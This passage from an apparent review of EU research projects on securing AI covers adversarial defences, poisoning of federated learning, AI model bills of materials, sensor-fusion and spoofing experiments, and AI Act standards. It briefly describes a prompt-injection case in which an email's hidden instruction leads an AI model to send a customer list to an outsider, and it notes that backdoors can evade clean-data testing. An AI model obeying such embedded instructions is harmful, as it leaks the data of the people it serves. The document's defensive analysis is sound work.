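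Refusing to answer also has drawbacks. Savva and colleagues report that GUIDE, another GuardAI method, gave an answer for at most 5 per cent of attacked images but for only about 87 per cent of ordinary ones. At that rate, a drone analysing ten images a second would reject more than one ordinary image every second, so it would need a fallback, such as a second sensor. Making the model refuse everything might also be enough for an attacker.

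### When participants poison a shared model

CoEvolution has published results on poisoning in federated learning, in which a server combines the participants' updates. Suppose ten participants each send a number whose sign gives the direction in which to adjust the model. Nine honest participants send +1 and one attacker sends −20. The mean is (9 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so a single attacker reverses the direction of training. The median, or middle value, is still +1, and would remain so even if the attacker sent −2,000.

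The median works only while attackers are in the minority. If five honest participants send +1 and five attackers send −20, the median is −9.5, the same as the mean.

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, tested this case, with five attackers among ten participants. The server tests each participant's model on some trusted data of its own, sorts the models into a low-error and a high-error group, and averages only the low-error group. The method does not require the number of attackers as an input.

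The simulations ran for 50 rounds, and the attacks began in round 15. Some attackers systematically mislabelled their training data, others reversed their updates, and others added random noise. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum is an existing defence that keeps the updates most similar to one another.

| Combination rule | No attack (%) | Mislabelled data (%) | Reversed updates (%) | Added noise (%) |
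|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67.3 | 31.8 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Median | 66.4 | 33.2 | 2.3 | 14.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 66.6 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Loss-based clustering | 67.0 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 64.9 |

Loss-based clustering loses only about two points under attack, but on these images it is no better than Multi-Krum. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, however, mislabelling cut Multi-Krum's accuracy to 49.8 per cent, while loss-based clustering kept 98.4 per cent. The attackers' updates resembled one another more than the honest ones did, so Multi-Krum selected the attackers' updates. Multi-Krum also requires the number of attackers to be specified in advance.

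All participants in these simulations had similar data, which is unusual in practice. One car may drive mostly in cities and another mostly on motorways. In *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) therefore gave participants uneven shares of each class. FedGreed ranks the models by their error on the server's data, then adds them to the average one by one, starting with the best, until the error stops falling. With mildly uneven data and eight of ten participants mislabelling, it reached 52.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while no other method exceeded 10 per cent, the level of guessing.

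FedGreed often failed against noise when participants' data was very uneven. Three noisy participants were enough to cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51 to 10 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it scored 19 per cent, while Multi-Krum scored 80. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that the server may be unable to tell an honest participant with unusual data from an attacker. They call the weakness rare, but accuracy fell below 20 per cent in seven of their nine tests that combined noise with very uneven data. This is a serious limitation because real participants often have uneven data.

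Both methods also depend on the server's trusted data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the server had about 5,000 labelled images for checking the models, as many as the average participant had for training. A company that already owns good test data could provide this, but a group of hospitals with no trusted centre might struggle. The attackers in the experiments acted independently and only tried to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor would be harder to catch this way, because a model that misbehaves only on inputs with a certain trigger can score well on clean data.

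### Instructions hidden in text

The topic's text does not mention prompt injection. In a typical attack, a company's AI assistant summarises an email that contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address.

The term "adversarial machine learning" broadly refers to any attack on a machine-learning system, which includes prompt injection. Prompt injection resembles evasion because the attacker changes the input, not the model. A proposal on it would probably have been eligible. But the Commission may have meant the term more narrowly, since it listed data poisoning separately even though the broad sense includes it. Its 2026 action plan also listed prompt injection separately from adversarial attacks.

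However, the usual definitions and defences do not transfer well to hidden instructions. Adversarial training as defined above needs a limit ε on the attacker's change and a correct label y. A hidden instruction can be a whole paragraph of ordinary text, so a limit on size has little meaning, and an email often has no single correct summary to use as y. The model has to distinguish the text it should work on from the instructions it should follow, which is a different problem from recognising a slightly altered ship. GuardAI's purifier would not help, because it removes small disturbances from images.

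None of the results above concerns prompt injection. GuardAI works with images, laser scans, positioning data and network traffic. CORDIS lists six cPAID publications. None has language models in its title, but one is a review based on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, and may discuss them. CoEvolution could most easily cover prompt injection, since it has no fixed application area and CORDIS lists 23 of its publications, but both of its papers on malicious participants use image classifiers.

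## Security by design, context awareness and certification

### A record that travels with the model

The Commission asked for a "security-by-design concept", but did not say which design decisions it should govern or what evidence would show that a team had followed it. CoEvolution addresses this gap with the AI model bill of materials (AIMBOM). It is modelled on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets a company quickly check whether it uses a library with a newly discovered flaw.

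Makris, Fournaris and colleagues (2025), in *CoEvolution*, describe a record that names a model's training data, its owner and users, and the software libraries it depends on. The record also holds a risk analysis, test results, a report on the defences added and a security credential. An entry for a model that tracks parts around a factory might look like this (all values are invented):

| Field | Entry |
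|---|---|
| Model | Parts locator 2.1, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Owner and users | Subcontractor A; vendor B; factory C |
| Training data | 40,000 radio readings from two factories |
| Libraries | Names and version numbers |
| Risk analysis | False radio signals could send parts to the wrong station |
| Security test | Typical error of 0.4 m, rising to 2.1 m with one hostile beacon |
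| Defences | Filter that discards implausible readings |
| Credential | Valid, issued 3 March 2027 |

The factory example is close to one of CoEvolution's two planned pilots, in which a manufacturer downloads applications from a marketplace. The vendor may have bought the AI inside from a subcontractor. The record would work in four steps:

1. The subcontractor submits its model to CoEvolution's hub. One engine lists the risks of the design, drawing on public catalogues of attacks, and another tests the model and its data for weaknesses. Both recommend defences.
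2. The subcontractor adds the defences, and the hub gathers the reports into an AIMBOM.
3. The vendor builds the model into an application. Before installing it, the manufacturer asks the hub whether the record is genuine and still valid.
4. Once the model is running, small modules inside it ("gadgets") report suspected attacks. The hub then updates the record, or revokes it if someone has compromised the model.

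This fits the topic well because it makes developers think about attacks early and lets a buyer see whether they did. But an AIMBOM does not make a model secure. It can list the training data correctly even if someone has poisoned them, and a model can pass every listed test and still contain a backdoor that nobody looked for. Makris and colleagues also expect some manufacturers to retrain a model for their own site, and the old test results may not hold for the adapted version.

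The hub also concentrates trust in one place. Makris and colleagues criticise ordinary federated learning because users have to trust a central server blindly, yet they describe part of their own hub as a "root of trust" for every AIMBOM. An attacker who controlled that part could approve a bad model or revoke a good one.

The CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0 formats already describe machine-learning components, and the consortium says it will consider them. The AIMBOM would mainly add the test results and the revocable credential. It would be of little use in a supply chain if other companies' tools could not read it.

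The 2025 paper describes a concept and does not test the hub. CORDIS has since listed technical reports on the project's "developed tools and techniques" and on security assurance and monitoring, so parts of the system probably exist. Their existence would not show that a manufacturer would choose better models with an AIMBOM than without one.

### cPAID's method and its five pilots

cPAID treats security by design as a way of working, which it calls MLPrivSecOps. The name adapts DevSecOps, the practice of running automatic security checks whenever developers change a program, instead of once before release. cPAID applies this to machine learning and adds privacy. Irish Tech News describes the aim as building privacy, security and explainability into every stage, from data collection to live operation.

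A team that retrains a wildfire detector on new images might, under such a method, first check the images for poisoning, then attack the retrained model and release it only if it resists attacks at least as well as the old one. This is close to what engineers usually mean by security by design. It works only if the checks are good and a failed check stops the release, which commercial deadlines can make difficult.

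The consortium plans to try its framework in five pilots:

- **Energy:** robots that monitor electric-vehicle batteries.
- **Surveillance:** drones on a 5G network that look for wildfires in remote forests.
- **Health:** remote medical devices that use AI.
- **Transport:** object detection on autonomous ships.
- **Cybersecurity awareness:** training for experts in simulated attacks.

The first four would seriously test the claim that one framework can protect AI on any platform, since a ship's camera and a medical device have little in common. UPV (2025), the Valencia university taking part, describes the fifth as a "cyber range", a simulated environment for training AI professionals in security. It could show that the training works, but not that the framework protects a model.

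According to the published record, all five pilots are still plans. Of the six publications that CORDIS lists for cPAID, the closest to a pilot is a 2026 conference paper on patch attacks against an object detector. In a patch attack, the attacker places a printed pattern in the scene. The paper is relevant to ships and drones, but its title does not link it to either pilot.

### GuardAI's defence recommender

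GuardAI is designing a system that picks a defence to suit the situation. Savva and colleagues describe a knowledge base of attacks and defences, in which each entry records the type of data, limits such as delay and energy use, and conditions such as movement and connectivity. The team will simulate attacks, rank the defences against them and train a recommendation model on the results. On a drone with a low battery, the model might choose a quick filter over a slow purifier.

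Savva and colleagues present the recommender as security by design in practice, but it only partly fits that description. An engineer could use it to choose defences before building a drone, which would be security by design. A drone that switches defences in flight is adapting to an attack after deployment, which is useful but closer to resilience.

The ranking is also only as reliable as the tests behind it. A recommender that ignored how hard each test was might prefer GuardAI's own purifier to a defence that scored lower on a harder test. Savva and colleagues have published no results for the recommender and describe most of it in the future tense.

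CoEvolution plans something similar, and Makris and colleagues give more detail on how it would weigh competing goals. The system would learn to choose the action with the highest total reward, for example a weighted sum:

R = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here each u is the benefit of an action for one goal, and each w is the weight of that goal. Suppose defence A scores 0.8 for protection and 0.3 for speed, while B scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 for protection and 0.3 for speed, A has the higher total, 0.65 against 0.62. With equal weights, B has the higher total, 0.70 against 0.55. The choice of weights is therefore a security decision. Makris and colleagues give throughput, delay, resource use and energy efficiency as example goals, none of which measures protection. An earlier stage would use threat intelligence to select the candidate defences, but a system trained only on those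 four goals would tend to pick the candidate with the least effect on performance and resource use.

### Context awareness from a second camera

The Commission did not define "context awareness", so the projects could choose what counts as context. CoEvolution uses the term broadly, for information about current attacks as well as any data from the place where a model runs. GuardAI's version is more concrete, and the project has some early measurements.

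One GuardAI experiment combines a colour camera with an infrared camera. Each has its own detector, which draws boxes around vehicles in drone images. The system compares the two detectors' boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the IoU is above 0.5, the system uses the infrared result instead of the colour result.

Savva and colleagues tested this with and without Gaussian noise, which is random variation in pixel values. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and lower when it makes false detections. The last column is calculated from their scores.

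| Detector | mAP without noise (%) | mAP with noise (%) | Share of score lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 39.87 | 16.23 | 59 |
| Colour and infrared | 53.31 | 20.89 | 61 |

The second camera adds 13.4 points to the detector's score on ordinary images and 4.7 points on noisy ones. But noise lowers the score by about 60 per cent with or without the second camera, so fusion did not make the detector relatively more resistant to noise.

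The fusion rule may be part of the reason. An infrared detection takes over when it overlaps with a colour detection, but if noise makes the colour detector miss a vehicle, there is no box to overlap with. Savva and colleagues do not say whether the system then keeps the infrared box. If it does not, the fallback fails when it is most needed. They also give no score for infrared alone, which might have done as well as the combination, and do not say whether the noise affected one camera or both.

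The Gaussian noise that Savva and colleagues use imitates a failing sensor, not an adversarial attack, although they call the set-up an "adversarial framework". As with the linear pedestrian detector, the result is therefore evidence about bad conditions rather than attackers.

Because the fusion rule lets infrared override colour, an attacker may be able to replace a correct answer with a wrong one by fooling only the infrared detector. Savva and colleagues say that infrared resists adversarial attacks, but in the same paper they call the vulnerability of such sensors "underexplored". GuardAI's planned drone trials, which are to use tampered video and physical objects placed in the scene, would be a much better test.

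### Checking a position against satellite images

GuardAI's other context experiment addresses satellite navigation, which an attacker can jam or spoof (imitate with false signals). The system starts with a rough position estimate, fetches a satellite image centred on it, and extracts visual features from that image and the vehicle's camera view. It then shifts and rotates the estimate until the two sets of features match, giving a corrected position and heading.

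Savva and colleagues tested the method for road vehicles on the FORD dataset. They report the improvement in percentages, from which the remaining errors follow:

| Starting error (m) | Reduction | Remaining error (m) | Distance corrected (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 20% | about 12 | about 3 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | over 66% | under 2.7 | over 5.3 |

The method removes the fewest metres of error when the starting error is largest. This is probably because the satellite image is centred on the wrong place, so a larger error leaves less of the camera's view in the image to match. In early tests with drone images, the method cut a 10 m position error by 26 per cent, to about 7.4 m, and the heading error by about 64 per cent.

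That pattern suits ordinary drift better than spoofing. A spoofer can shift the position by more than 15 m, and an error of several hundred metres would make the system retrieve a satellite image of another street. The system might still detect the mismatch and raise an alarm, which would be valuable, but Savva and colleagues report no such test. It seems a more promising defence to take the rough position from another source, such as the vehicle's own record of its movements, which a false satellite signal does not directly affect.

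Other parts of GuardAI's work on context have no published results. The team plans to compare compact fingerprints of images to detect tampering. It also plans to have each vehicle or drone calculate its own "situational awareness" score, which the system would then combine with the scores of the rest of the group. A compromised drone could report a falsely high score, so the combination rule would face the same difficulty as federated learning with dishonest participants.

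Context awareness is supported by more measurements than the topic's other notions, and GuardAI's two experiments fit the Commission's wording well. They show that extra information improves performance in poor conditions, but neither yet shows that it helps against an attacker who knows about the extra information and targets it too.

### What a certifier would need

The Commission left certification to the future and set no requirements for it. A certifier would need at least three things:

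- a **threat model**, which states what the attacker can change, how much they know about the system and how many attempts they get;
- a **metric**, such as robust accuracy, with a fixed way of measuring it;
- a **pass mark**.

If certification required 70 per cent robust accuracy by majority vote, the purifier DiffPure would pass under a threat model that allowed only BPDA but fail badly under one that allowed exact gradients, based on tests by Kassis and colleagues. The attack would therefore have to be specified in the certificate.

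The certifier would also have to decide when a certificate expires. Retraining or compressing a model can change its robustness, and researchers may find a stronger attack a month after the test.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The closest thing to a legal requirement is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which obliges developers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout the system's life. Systems must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example through backups, and must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

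The article covers more kinds of attack than the 2023 topic, but doesn't specify a threat model or a pass mark. It leaves much of the measurement to benchmarks and standards.

Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as safety components in critical infrastructure, robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications. cPAID's medical devices could well qualify. The Act as adopted in 2024 leaves most vehicles, aircraft and ships to their own sectors' laws, which must later take the Act's requirements into account, so Article 15 may apply to GuardAI's cars and drones only indirectly.

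None of this is binding yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. All three projects will have ended before the first new date.

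### The missing standards

Late standards were one reason for the delay. A system that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, they missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025.

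The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, arrived in October 2026. It covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, and includes no test of whether a model withstands attack. The other harmonised standards were still in development that month.

The important standard for this topic is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity for AI systems ("pr" marks a draft). The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It has separate clauses on measures against poisoning and evasion, and another on threats to generative AI. Its testing chapter covers the choice of relevant attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing (in which experts play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. These headings closely match what a certifier needs.

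StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the draft, promises "objective criteria". However, in the contents list, the clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with two other testing clauses and the start of the next chapter, which leaves little room for numerical pass marks for systems as different as a drone and a recruitment tool. Developers will probably have to set and justify their own thresholds.

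Robustness may fall under a different standard. An earlier list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, includes a separate draft on accuracy and robustness, though the numbering has since changed. Separate standards would be awkward for adversarial attacks, which affect both robustness and cybersecurity.

DIN, the German standards body, took comments on the cybersecurity draft until 15 July 2026 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC may be able to finish it faster than usual, because a temporary measure lets AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee then deals with comments in the next version, so the first version could have known weaknesses.

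The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to show outsiders more of how these standards are developed.

A harmonised standard is not a certification scheme, and developers of many high-risk systems can assess their own compliance without an outside certifier. Under the AI Act, a system certified through a scheme from the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act is also presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The topic may have been written with this kind of scheme in mind.

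### What the projects have given to standards

There is no published evidence that any of the three projects has contributed text or test methods to a standard. Individual researchers may sit on standards committees, but a project's list of results would not necessarily include this.

GuardAI has the clearest plan. Savva and colleagues list as future work evaluation protocols that link resilience measures to the AI Act and European and international AI standards, along with benchmarks for the project's three application areas. The drone trials will measure response time, false positives, false negatives and a "robustness index", defined as the rate of successful defence. These metrics are reasonable, but the index will need a stated threat model.

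cPAID's formal commitment is modest. Its objectives in CORDIS promise guidelines that "aspire to promote research toward developing certification schemes", which is several steps away from a scheme. CDSL, the VUB research group that handles the project's legal and ethical work, puts the aim more boldly as "certified AI systems". No certificate of that kind can come from the project alone, because someone else has to set the requirements and check them.

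CoEvolution could contribute through the AIMBOM. The draft cybersecurity standard has a chapter on documentation, with clauses on vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and testing, and an AIMBOM would hold much of the same information. Matching the AIMBOM's fields to those clauses would take fairly little work and would make the record useful to companies that must comply with the Act.

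The projects are probably too late to shape the first version of the cybersecurity standard, since the enquiry closed more than a year before they end. The second version is a better opportunity. If the first is published without a final vote, the committee is due to start on the second immediately afterwards, and by then GuardAI may have trial results to offer.
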